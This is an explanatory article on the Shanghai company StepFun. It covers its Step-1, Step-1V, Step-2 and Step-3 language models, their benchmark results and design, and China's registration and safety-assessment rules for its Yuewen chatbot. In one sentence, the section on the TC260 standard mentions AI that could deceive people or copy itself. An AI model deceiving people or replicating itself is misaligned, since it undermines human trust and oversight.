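# StepFun's Step-1 and Step-2 language models and the Yuewen chatbot

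## StepFun and its first models, Step-1 and Step-1V

StepFun (Jieyue Xingchen, 阶跃星辰) is a Shanghai company that develops large language models. Jiang Daxin, until then a Microsoft executive, founded it in April 2023 with Zhu Yibo and Jiao Binxing. The company had little public presence for most of its first year. It released its first models, Step-1 and Step-1V, in March 2024. Step-1 reads and writes text, and Step-1V can also read images. The much larger Step-2 and the consumer chatbot Yuewen also date from 2024.

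China had at least 200 large language models by mid-2024, according to Chen in *Shanghai AI start-up founded by ex-Microsoft engineers bets on ‘scaling law’*. Among so many, StepFun attracted attention mainly for the size of its models, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Step-1V had more than 100 billion parameters, and by June 2024 StepFun was testing a model with more than a trillion. Investors and journalists later counted the company among China's six "AI tigers".

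Jiang had spent sixteen years at Microsoft. Pandaily's *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business* traces his career. He earned a doctorate in computer science at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2005, taught at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and joined Microsoft Research Asia in March 2007, where he worked on data mining and search. In 2011 he moved to STCA, a Microsoft organisation that develops products such as the Bing search engine. In March 2023, a month before StepFun's founding, Microsoft promoted him to vice president, with a team of more than 400 scientists and engineers working on Bing.

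Sources disagree about where in Microsoft Jiang was chief scientist. Chen calls him the former chief scientist of the company's Asian research institute, while Pandaily attaches the title to both the institute and STCA. Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026) lists him as corporate vice president and as deputy managing director and chief scientist of STCA, though its summary line also links the chief scientist title to the institute. STCA is more plausible because, according to Pandaily, Jiang joined the institute as an associate researcher and left its staff four years later, which is very little time to become its chief scientist. Tech Buzz China expands STCA as "Search Technology Center Asia", but Microsoft's *Qi Zhang*, a profile of another executive there, has "Software Technology Center Asia".

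Before StepFun, Zhu headed AI infrastructure at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Cheng reports in *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?* that he ran StepFun's systems work and later became chief technology officer. The chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, was a core author of ResNet, an influential design for image-recognition networks.

### The bet on scale

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make these predictions more accurate on a very large body of text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once, including both input and output. A multimodal model handles text and other kinds of data, such as images or sound.

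StepFun's strategy relied on the scaling law, the observation that a model's error falls predictably as its parameters, training data and computation grow. Researchers usually express it as a power law, in which the error is proportional to the computation raised to a small negative exponent. If the exponent were −0.05, for example, each doubling of computation would lower the error by a little over 3%, so each further gain would require more computation than the last. This error is in predicting tokens, so lowering it does not guarantee a given gain on any particular task.

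At a press briefing in Shanghai in June 2024, Chen reported, Zhu named computing power, systems, data and algorithms as the core of StepFun's effort. He expected China's demand for computing power to be never-ending. Jiang later told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that StepFun started late because it first wanted to build up enough capacity for trillion-parameter models, according to Cheng.

Hardware was the obvious obstacle, because US export controls have restricted the sale of Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Asked about the restrictions at the briefing, Zhu called the difficulties "manageable" and did not elaborate. StepFun was then developing a computing centre in Shanghai that it expected to be among China's leading AI facilities.

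Later papers add some detail to Zhu's answer. *Step-Audio* (2025), a StepFun technical report on a speech system, describes training on thousands of Nvidia H800 chips. *DistTrain* (2024), which the StepFun report cites for part of its training method, used a production cluster of A800s. Neither paper identifies the chips that trained Step-1. Nvidia made the H800 and A800 for the Chinese market, with slower links between chips than the unrestricted versions had, until the US government blocked them too in October 2023. StepFun therefore had access to large numbers of capable chips, though not the best ones. Slow links matter because a model with 130 billion parameters does not fit on one chip. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, it occupies about 260 gigabytes, more than three 80-gigabyte chips can hold, and training needs several times that. The chips must exchange data constantly,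 and the software that coordinates them determines how much of their capacity is wasted.

### Step-1

StepFun's documents describe Step-1 as a "hundred-billion-parameter" model. The phrase translates a Chinese term (千亿) for a size class rather than an exact count. *Step-Audio* describes Step-1 more precisely as a text model with 130 billion parameters.

StepFun's *Model overview* for its text models recommends Step-1 for writing, bilingual communication, question answering and logical reasoning. It also describes the model as strong in mathematics and coding, but gives no scores. Customers used Step-1 through an API and paid more for versions with longer context windows. The overview lists step-1-8k and step-1-32k, where "k" stands for 1,000 tokens, and StepFun also sold 128k and 256k versions for long documents. The window had to hold both the customer's input and the model's answer, so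 a customer who sent 7,000 tokens to the 8k version could get an answer of at most 1,000.

March 2024 is the best-supported release date. *如何引入多模态大模型，丰富你的产品体验* (Bai 白宦成, 2025), a conference talk by a StepFun product manager, begins its timeline of the company's models in that month. The bibliography of *Step-Audio* gives February 2024 as the access date for StepFun's page about Step-1, which would imply a slightly earlier release. But Step-Audio itself came out in February 2025, so the year may well be a misprint. Cheng reports that StepFun completed training within two months and on the first attempt, though no published training log supports this. If true, it was a considerable engineering result for a new team, since hardware faults and numerical instability often interrupt runs of this size.

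StepFun appears never to have published a technical report on Step-1. It has not disclosed what text it trained the model on, how many tokens it used or how much computation the training took. It also did not release the original weights, the learned parameter values that outsiders would need to run and examine the model themselves.

The praise in StepFun's documentation reflects the standards of 2024. In the same overview, StepFun recommends a newer model, step-2-mini, which it says matches Step-1's quality at much lower cost. A later version of the page lists context windows only for Step 3.5 Flash and Step 3.7 Flash, both 256k tokens.

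### Step-1V

Step-1V accepted text and images and produced only text. StepFun's *Model overview* for vision models lists context windows of 8k and 32k tokens. The number of tokens each image used depended on its resolution. A request could contain up to 50 images totaling up to 20 megabytes, and StepFun advised customers to keep the longest side of each image below 4,096 pixels. The model read JPG, PNG, WebP and static GIF files. StepFun warned that small type and rotated or cropped images could impair recognition, that object counts were estimates, and that customers should not rely on the output where an error would have serious consequences.

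The *Step-1V* entry in LLM Reference, an online catalogue of models, dates the release to 1 March 2024, although the first of the month may be only a placeholder. StepFun launched a newer model in the same line, Step-1.5V, in July 2024, according to Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series*.

StepFun has not disclosed how it joined image input to the language model in Step-1V. Most systems of the period used a separate network, called an image encoder, to convert a picture into lists of numbers. A small connecting network then converted these into a form the language model could process alongside text tokens. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* (2024), a paper on the competing Chinese model InternVL 1.5, describes this design, with a 6-billion-parameter encoder attached to a 20-billion-parameter language model. StepFun's later speech work also combined a text model with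 an image encoder. Step-1V probably followed the same pattern, with Step-1 or a close relative as its language model, but this is an inference from its name, size and date.

*VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports results for dozens of models on the same eight image tests. Step-1V came eighth of twenty in its table of the ten best commercial and ten best open models as of 30 June 2024. The table below compares Step-1V's scores with those of the leader, OpenAI's GPT-4o, and of InternVL 1.5, the best open model.

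| Test | Subject | Step-1V | GPT-4o | InternVL 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | General ability | 78.0 | 82.2 | 79.7 |
| MMStar | Questions that require the image | 50.0 | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| MMMU | University-level subjects | 49.9 | 69.2 | 46.8 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 44.8 | 61.3 | 54.7 |
| HallusionBench | Resistance to illusions and invention | 48.4 | 55.0 | 47.4 |
| AI2D | Diagrams | 79.2 | 84.6 | 80.6 |
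| OCRBench (of 1,000) | Reading text in images | 625 | 736 | 720 |
| MMVet | Open-ended answers | 63.3 | 69.1 | 55.4 |
| Average (of 100) | | 59.5 | 69.9 | 61.7 |

These results complicate the case for larger models. InternVL 1.5 scored higher on average with about 26 billion parameters, at most about a quarter as many as Step-1V. Its lead was greatest in mathematics and in reading text. Step-1V did better on university subjects and open-ended answers, where broad knowledge counts for more. Duan and colleagues suggest that larger language models may give commercial systems that kind of advantage, but they could not confirm it. They also caution that content filters, which make some commercial models refuse certain questions, may lower the scores. They estimate a loss of at least 2% for GPT-4o and 4% for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and give no estimate for Step-1V.

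Step-1V's best result in 2024 was on CCBench, a test of Chinese culture. *How Far Are We to GPT-4V?* lists its score as 71.2, the highest in a comparison that included InternVL 1.5 (69.8) and OpenAI's GPT-4V (46.5). Most of the other Step-1V figures in that paper match those of Duan and colleagues to the decimal. The paper used mainly the same evaluation software and took some results from a shared leaderboard, so the two tables should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

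In a separate study, *Assessing Image Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhenhui Jiang, Li and Xu put questions in Chinese to 20 models and had at least three people rate each response on a seven-point scale. Step-1V came fourth with 68.3 points out of 100, behind GPT-4o (73.7), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (72.2) and MiniMax's Hailuo AI (68.6), which used online search. Safety and responsibility made up a quarter of the total. Step-1V scored 70.9 in that category, while several Chinese competitors scored below 55. Without that category, Step-1V would fall to fifth and Alibaba's Qwen-VL would rise from sixth to third.

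In Volcengine's *用阶跃星辰AI大模型批量识别图片中的文本*, one user tried to turn pictures of an exhibitor list into spreadsheets with Step-1V. The user found that the model recognised some of the content but that the results were not yet usable. The trial is weak evidence against the model because the script, which ChatGPT had written, required tab-separated columns but did not instruct Step-1V to produce them.

Step-1V is now outdated. In the *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026), StepFun reports that its vision model with only 10 billion parameters rivals open models ten to twenty times larger.

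### The reuse of Step-1 in Step-Audio

StepFun also built a speech model by continuing to train the finished Step-1 text model on audio, so that the new model could draw on what Step-1 had learned about language.

StepFun first converted sound into tokens using two tokenizers, one with 1,024 codes for the sounds of speech and another with 4,096 for meaning and rough acoustic character. It added these 5,120 audio tokens to the model's vocabulary, then trained the model in three stages on a total of about 3.3 trillion tokens of audio, text and images. The first stage trained the model to continue audio recordings, the second mixed speech with text, and the third added transcription and reading aloud. Throughout, StepFun kept text in the mixture and changed the old parameters only slowly, to limit the loss of Step-1's existing abilities. In the version for live conversation, the large model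 takes in audio and produces a text answer, which a separate 3-billion-parameter speech model helps turn into sound.

The report's detailed figures on data and chips cover this continued training, not the original training of Step-1. StepFun released the weights of the conversational version, Step-Audio-Chat, with all 130 billion parameters. Further training has altered the model, but it is the closest available substitute for the original Step-1, which StepFun has not published.

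## Step-2: how the trillion-parameter model works and how it scored

Step-2 has more than a trillion parameters, nearly eight times as many as Step-1. It is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. StepFun previewed it in March 2024 and released the official version that July.

In a report from about the start of April, the brokerage Guosen Securities (国信证券, 2024) listed the preview among three models that StepFun released that March. The timeline in Bai 白's talk appears to give the same month. StepFun was still testing a trillion-parameter model in June, so the preview was probably not a finished product. The company had started on MoE models only in late 2023, according to *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), its technical report on a later model.

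StepFun presented the official version of Step-2 at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. According to Pandaily, the company claimed that the model came close to GPT-4 in mathematics, logic, programming, knowledge, creativity and extended dialogue. Pandaily gives no scores to support the claim. OpenAI had released GPT-4 sixteen months earlier, but *Chinese developers vaunt their intelligence at technology exhibition* (2024), an article on the conference, still calls it the benchmark model.

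At the same event, Jiang Daxin called a trillion parameters "the basic threshold for achieving AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The scaling law describes a smooth decline in error, with no such threshold.

In 2021, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0, with 1.75 trillion parameters, so Step-2 was not the first Chinese model of this size. *Chinese AGI Startup 'StepFun' Developed 'Step-2'* (2024), an unsigned blog post, calls Step-2 the first trillion-parameter MoE model from a Chinese company.

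### How a mixture of experts works

A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. In a "dense" model, every token uses every parameter of these networks. An MoE model replaces many of the feed-forward networks with groups of experts. In each group, a small network called a router chooses which experts process each token.

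The router first computes a score for each expert from the token's vector, x. It keeps the k experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into weights that add up to one. The chosen experts process x, and the layer adds their outputs in proportion to the weights:

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The weight is zero for every expert outside the top k, so the model does not need to run those experts. Suppose a layer has four experts, k is 2, and the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and −1. Weights are usually made proportional to e raised to the score, which gives the first two experts weights of about 0.73 and 0.27. The layer's output is 0.73 times the first expert's output plus 0.27 times the second's. The next token may go to different experts, and each MoE layer selects experts separately.

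*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on this design, describes models with 4 to 4,096 experts, each with four experts active per input. The largest model had 24% lower perplexity, a measure of error in predicting words, than a conventional model that used about the same computation.

Another comparison in the paper held the total at about 4.3 billion parameters and increased the computation per word from roughly 9 million operations to 143 million. Perplexity fell from 34.1 to 28.0. A model's quality therefore depends on both the total number of parameters and how many of them are used for each token.

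Routing can also waste parameters, because several experts may learn the same common knowledge. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed shared experts that process every token and hold this common knowledge, so that the others can specialise. StepFun later adopted the idea in Step-3, where each MoE layer sends a token to 3 of 48 experts and to one shared expert. StepFun's *Step3* page acknowledges that some experts still "died" in training. The router kept sending them tokens, but their output weights had shrunk until they contributed almost nothing, although their parameters still counted towards the model's total.

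### What a trillion parameters cost

An MoE model saves computation but not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token. A trillion parameters at two bytes each occupy 2 terabytes, which would fill 25 graphics chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for the text being processed. A more compressed format with one byte per parameter would halve the memory needed for the parameters.

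Computation per token depends mainly on the active parameters, those used to process that token. A common estimate is two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a dense trillion-parameter model would need about 2 trillion operations per token. Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter MoE model from the Chinese startup Moonshot, activates 32 billion parameters per token, according to AIwire (2025), so it needs about 64 billion operations, roughly a quarter of what a dense model of Step-1's size would need.

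StepFun appears never to have disclosed Step-2's active parameter count. Pandaily's report on the July launch calls the architecture innovative but does not specify how many experts it had, whether they differed in size, or whether any were shared. StepFun's model documentation gives only the "trillion-parameter scale" and a context window of 16,000 tokens. Without the active parameter count, outsiders cannot estimate the computation behind an answer or compare Step-2's efficiency with that of other models.

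### LiveBench

The most detailed outside scores for Step-2 come from LiveBench, a benchmark designed to limit two common faults in language-model tests. Models may have seen the questions in their training data, and human or AI judges may reward style over correctness. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,000 questions in 18 tasks, many based on recent competitions, papers, news and datasets. The developers replace about a sixth of the questions at each update and keep new ones private for a month. A program scores each answer against a known solution or a checkable rule.

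The 18 tasks fall into six categories. A model's score in a category is the average of its task scores, and its overall score is the average of its six category scores. White and colleagues tested 40 models and published category scores for the top 15. The StepFun entry is step-2-16k-202411, a version from November 2024. The table compares it with OpenAI's GPT-4o and with the leader, OpenAI's o1-preview.

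| Category | Step-2 | GPT-4o (August 2024) | o1-preview | Step-2's place among the fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 46.9 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 12th |
| Data analysis | 54.9 | 52.9 | 64.0 | 5th |
| Instruction following | 79.9 | 68.6 | 74.6 | 2nd |
| Language | 44.5 | 47.6 | 68.7 | 9th |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 48.2 | 62.9 | 10th |
| Reasoning | 55.5 | 53.9 | 67.4 | 7th |
| Overall | 55.1 | 53.8 | 64.7 | 7th |

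Step-2 was the only model from a Chinese developer in the top fifteen. It finished ahead of both GPT-4 versions in the comparison, GPT-4 Turbo and an earlier preview, which ranked outside the top fifteen. This supports StepFun's claim to have approached GPT-4, although the tested version of Step-2 came out four months after the claim.

Step-2 scored higher than GPT-4o overall only because of instruction following, where it led by 11.3 points. That category added about 1.9 points to its overall lead, and the other five together reduced it by about 0.6. Without instruction following, Step-2 would average 50.1 and GPT-4o 50.8, and Step-2 would drop from seventh to eighth among the fifteen models.

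In the instruction-following tasks, a model receives a news article from *The Guardian* and must paraphrase, simplify or summarise it, or write a story based on it, while following rules such as a minimum length or a ban on commas. The score measures only whether the model follows these rules, so a dull or inaccurate summary can earn full marks. This skill is useful to a business that needs output in a fixed format, but of the six categories, instruction following correlates least with overall performance (0.82, against 0.95 for mathematics). Relative to its overall score, Step-2 did best at paraphrasing under such rules and worst at writing programs from scratch.

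Step-2's overall lead over GPT-4o, 1.3 points, is also small for a test of this size. If all 1,000 questions counted equally and each answer were marked right or wrong, a score near 55 would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The two models were probably about equal in English, with different strengths. LiveBench had no tasks in other languages, so the scores do not measure Step-2's Chinese, which mattered more to most of StepFun's customers.

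The results offer limited support for StepFun's emphasis on scale. Dracarys2, a model with only 72 billion parameters, scored 50.1 overall, five points behind Step-2. It did better than Step-2 in mathematics (50.6) and much better in coding (56.6).

### Fifth place or seventh

In November 2024 Step-2 gained publicity as the fifth-best model on LiveBench, but it ranks seventh in the table that White and colleagues published later. The blog post that reported fifth place is dated 20 November. The two models directly above Step-2 in the later table are experimental versions of Google's Gemini, dated 14 and 21 November in their names. The second came out after the post, and if the first was not yet on the leaderboard either, Step-2 would have been fifth.

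The questions had probably changed too. The post gives Step-2 scores of 46.87 in coding and 48.88 in mathematics, which match the later table after rounding. Its scores of 86.57 for instruction following and 58.67 for reasoning are well above the later 79.9 and 55.5. New questions in those two categories would explain why only those scores changed, and they could also have changed the order of closely matched models.

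Fifth place probably refers to a ranking of models rather than companies. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had models above Step-2 in the later table, so StepFun would have been fourth among companies. Only a copy of the leaderboard from that day could confirm this.

### Later tests

Step-2 did much worse the following year on olympiad problems. In *Evaluation of Olympiad Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts* (2025), Zhenhui Jiang, Lu and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong gave 37 models the problems in Chinese and combined marks for correctness, logical coherence and originality of method. Step-2 scored 7 and shared last place with two other Chinese models. GPT-4o, its near equal on LiveBench, scored 12, and OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 48.

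By then many competitors were reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer, but Step-2 was not. In a broader reasoning test of 36 models, the same Hong Kong group found that Step-2 produced only 2.78 tokens for each token of the question, among the lowest ratios in the test. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, produced about 31. Step-2's short answers made it economical but left it little room to work through a hard problem.

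Step-2 is not a reasoning model, but that explains only part of its olympiad result. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model either, scored 22, slightly more than the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. StepFun's own reasoning model, Step R1-V-Mini, scored 28, four times Step-2's score, and tied for seventh place. Its name suggests that it is much smaller than Step-2.

LiveBench scores also rose. The highest on LLM Stats' *LiveBench 20241125* page is 79.6, from Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B A22B Thinking, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. The page covers only 14 models and a question set from late November 2024, so stronger models may have scored higher, and the figure is only roughly comparable with Step-2's 55.1.

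### step-2-mini and a cheaper form of attention

The cheaper step-2-mini, which StepFun recommended while Step-2 remained on sale, had a context window of 32,000 tokens, twice that of Step-2. StepFun built it on a new method called multi-matrix factorization attention (MFA), which uses fewer computing resources to handle earlier text.

In attention, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens to weight each one, then combines their values using those weights. Many units called heads do this in parallel. To avoid repeating work, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a "KV cache". In standard attention, each head has its own keys and values. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the model rereads it for every token it writes.

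With MFA, many query heads share a single key and value, and the large matrix that produces the queries is split into two thinner ones. Step-3, which uses MFA throughout, has 64 query heads in each layer, with 256 numbers per head. A single matrix that turned each 7,168-number token vector into all 64 queries would have about 117 million parameters. Step-3 instead compresses the vector to 2,048 numbers and then expands it, which takes about 48 million parameters. Each layer stores one key and one value for each earlier token, a total of 512 numbers. Across 61 layers and a text of about 8,000 tokens, this cache takes roughly 256 megabytes at one byte per number. Storing a separate key and value of the same size for every head would take 64 times as much.

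*Multi-matrix Factorization Attention* (2024), co-written by StepFun's chief scientist, Zhang Xiangyu, reports higher benchmark accuracy than standard attention with up to 87.5% less cache. The saving is smaller than 64-fold because it depends on the number and size of the heads in the models compared. A variant that also derives the values from the keys halves the cache again but slightly reduces quality. The experiments did not measure the speed of a complete system or test the method on larger models.

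### Step-3 and the trillion-parameter claim

StepFun announced Step-3 in July 2025, a year after the official release of Step-2. It has 321 billion parameters, including 5 billion for reading images, and is less than a third the size of Step-2. It activates 38 billion parameters for each token of text. StepFun says the model runs on eight 48-gigabyte chips when most parameters are stored at one byte each. A trillion parameters stored that way would need 21 such chips for the weights alone.

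The reduction in size was part of an effort to lower the cost of each answer. The Step-3 technical report argues that neither the total nor the active parameter count predicts this cost well. It estimates that an earlier Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters costs only 10% less to run than DeepSeek-V3, despite having 65% fewer total parameters and 40% fewer active ones, and that Step-3 costs about 40% less than either, although it activates more parameters than both. The report attributes most of the difference to attention. For each token in a text of about 32,000 tokens, Step-3's attention needs 22% as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's.

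These are StepFun's own theoretical estimates, which assume that each model runs on well-chosen hardware in an efficient arrangement. StepFun also measured a working system, in which Step-3 produced 4,039 tokens per second per chip, compared with a reported 2,324 for DeepSeek-V3. StepFun also wanted Step-3 to run on cheaper hardware, and Huawei's Ascend chips could already run it when StepFun announced the model.

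Jiang gave a commercial reason for the new direction. Li Wenyao 李文瑶 (2025), in *阶跃星辰发布新一代基模Step 3 将面向全球开源*, quotes him as saying that the rapid move from Step-1 to Step-2 had made the company think about which model best suits applications. He said performance had improved markedly but questioned whether that was the same as value, and he wanted development to start from customers' needs. He did not withdraw the claim about a trillion parameters, but if that number had been the threshold for the company's main goal, a flagship with a third as many would be hard to explain except as a decision to put customers' costs first.

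Jiang's claim is nearly untestable because he tied it to AGI without defining the term. It has also been a poor guide to ability, since models with far fewer parameters overtook Step-2 within about a year, helped by reasoning training and better design. StepFun's comparison table for Step-3 omits Step-2, so it does not show how much the company's own models improved between the two.

Moonshot still built very large models as StepFun moved to smaller ones. It released the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 in the same month that StepFun announced Step-3, and followed it in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) is smaller than Step-3, with 196 billion parameters, of which it activates 11 billion. Kimi K2 is larger than Step-3 but activates fewer parameters per token, 32 billion against 38 billion. Its extra size gives it more experts to choose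 from but requires more memory.

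## The Yuewen chatbot, state registration and censorship

Yuewen (跃问) is the general-purpose chatbot through which StepFun offered its language models to the Chinese public. StepFun introduced it in 2024 and later renamed it StepAI (阶跃AI). The exact launch date is unconfirmed, but Pandaily reported that StepFun was promoting its consumer apps by July 2024, at the conference where it released Step-2. Yuewen presumably ran on Step-1 at first and on Step-2 later.

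StepAI ranked outside China's top ten AI apps by monthly users in March 2026, according to data from the research company QuestMobile cited by Guo Tian 郭添 (2026) in *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念*. ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek led the ranking. Guo gives no user count for StepAI.

StepFun also ran Bubble Duck (冒泡鸭), an app for role-playing with AI characters. According to Guo, the company stopped promoting it and moved it into StepAI. StepFun has since focused more on building its models into phones and cars.

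### Filing, registration and the lighter procedure

As a public chatbot, Yuewen falls under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法), which cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued the measures with six other state bodies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use such technology without offering it to the public. StepFun could therefore train and test Step-1 privately under the exemption, but the exemption did not cover opening Yuewen to the public.

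Article 17 also requires the provider of any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. That description easily fits a chatbot that can discuss public affairs with millions of people. Xie Shipo 解石坡 and Zhao Pan 赵攀 (2023) call the assessment and filing the core regulatory requirements for such products in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, an analysis for the law firm Han Kun. They also describe how app stores can enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT services, telling the developers that they lacked the permits required under earlier rules on synthetic content.

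In practice there are three procedures, and English-language coverage often calls all of them "registration". *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the Guangzhou city government, explains how they differ. Shanghai, where StepFun is based, may handle some details differently.

Algorithm filing (算法备案) is the oldest of the three and also applies to ordinary recommendation systems. The provider first files details about itself and then about the algorithm, including its type, its uses and a self-assessment of its safety. The provider must file within ten working days after the service starts. It must also display its filing number and publish a description of how the algorithm works and what it is for.

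Model registration (大模型备案) applies to the generative AI service itself and comes before the launch. The provider obtains a form from the provincial office of the CAC, carries out its own assessment and submits the results with its user agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and test accounts. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If satisfied, the office passes the application to the national CAC, which reviews it again and issues a registration number. An applicant that fails the provincial stage must revise its documents or adjust the model before trying again.

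The lighter procedure (登记) is for a service that calls a model someone else has already registered, for example through an API. The service's provider does not have to submit a security assessment report. StepFun's registration was commercially important because a Chinese company could use the lighter procedure for a public chatbot built on Step-1 only if StepFun had registered the model first.

Scholars disagree about whether model registration amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts the views of Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan. Zhang reports lawyers' observations that many companies now only register their assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence, while Sheehan reaches essentially the opposite conclusion. The Guangzhou procedure supports Sheehan's view, because a provider that must pass two rounds of review before it receives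 a number needs permission, even if the process is formally called registration.

The name, date and number of StepFun's own registration are unconfirmed. StepFun very probably has one, because it has openly promoted a consumer chatbot built on its own models, for which the lighter procedure would not have been enough. This can be checked in the CAC's regularly updated list of registered services, which gives their names and numbers. A press report that StepFun "launched" a model would not confirm registration, since a company can announce a model or offer a limited trial before the public service is registered.

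Registration became common as the market grew. On 30 April 2024, the Shanghai office issued a notice on how it would accept applications (Mok, 2024, *Announcement on Accepting the Record Filing of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*). The Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality put the city's total at 60 models for 2024. By 3 August 2026, the total had reached 211 services, according to TechNode's *Shanghai registers 11 more generative AI services taking total to 211* (2026), though the two counts may not cover quite the same things.

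Nationally, the CAC had registered 439 services by 30 June 2025, and local offices had recorded another 233 under the lighter procedure, as MLex reported in *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025). The first two months of 2026 brought 48 new registrations and 46 new entries under the lighter procedure, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). So many services are listed that being listed does not distinguish StepFun from its competitors.

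### The safety assessment in 2024

The assessment that accompanied a registration in 2024 followed the technical document TC260-003, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released it on 29 February 2024, shortly before StepFun released Step-1. Three of the other "AI tigers", Zhipu, Baichuan and MiniMax, helped draft it, but StepFun is not on the list of drafters.

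The document lists 31 risks in five groups. A provider must build a keyword list and several banks of test questions to cover them. The table gives the minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Number of risks | Keywords per risk | Questions that test answers, per risk | Questions the model should refuse, per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | 200 | 50 | 20 |
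| Discrimination | 9 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful content in sensitive services, such as medicine | 2 | None set | 20 | None set |
| Minimum for the whole list or bank | 31 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 500 |

The first group is the most political. It includes incitement to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harm to the country's image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, "false and harmful information", and any other content that Chinese law prohibits.

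The minimums for individual risks add up to far less than the overall minimums. For keywords, they come to 2,500 out of 10,000, and the provider decides how to distribute the other 7,500. The provider must update the keyword list at least once a week and the main question banks once a month. TC260 did not publish a list of forbidden words or questions, so two companies could meet the standard while blocking different things.

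Another bank contains at least 500 questions that the model should *not* refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. To comply, a chatbot must therefore answer many questions about China while avoiding the 31 risks.

The provider, or an outside company it hires, then draws samples and compares the results with fixed pass marks:

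- **Training data:** at least 96% of 4,000 or more items checked by hand must be free of all 31 risks. Automated checks of at least a tenth of the data must find 98% free of them.
- **Answers:** at least 90% of the model's answers to 1,000 or more test questions must be free of the risks. The provider repeats this check with human reviewers, keywords and a classification model, which sorts text into categories.
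- **Refusals:** the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of 300 or more questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of 300 or more that it should answer.

Given 300 questions it should refuse, a model must refuse at least 285 (95%) to pass. A model that would refuse only 93% of the whole bank would still pass this refusal test by chance about one time in ten. Given 300 permitted questions, the model may refuse at most 15 (5%).

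The results go into a report. If the company does the assessment itself, three responsible people, including its legal representative, must sign the report. A failed item does not automatically end the application. The company must explain the failure and, if its measures fell short, say how it plans to meet the requirement. The authorities then decide what to do with the application.

TC260 also required providers to assess their supply of chips and software, including its stability. This was awkward for any company that relied on Nvidia chips under US export controls, as StepFun did for at least some of its training. The document also advises providers to watch for AI that could deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons, but it does not set a test or pass mark for any of these dangers.

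### The 2025 standard

The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), has since succeeded TC260-003, taking effect on 1 November 2025. The 31 risks, the sizes of the lists and question banks, and the pass marks are essentially the same. The drafters this time included MiniMax, 01.AI and DeepSeek, but again not StepFun.

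The 2025 standard changed the legal form of some requirements. Its main text includes the 90% pass mark for safe answers and the duty to refuse extreme questions and answer all others. The list of risks, the question banks and the 95% and 5% limits on refusals are in appendices marked "for reference". The "T" in "GB/T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory. These distinctions may matter little to an applicant, because the authorities can still use the reference methods when they decide whether to register a service.

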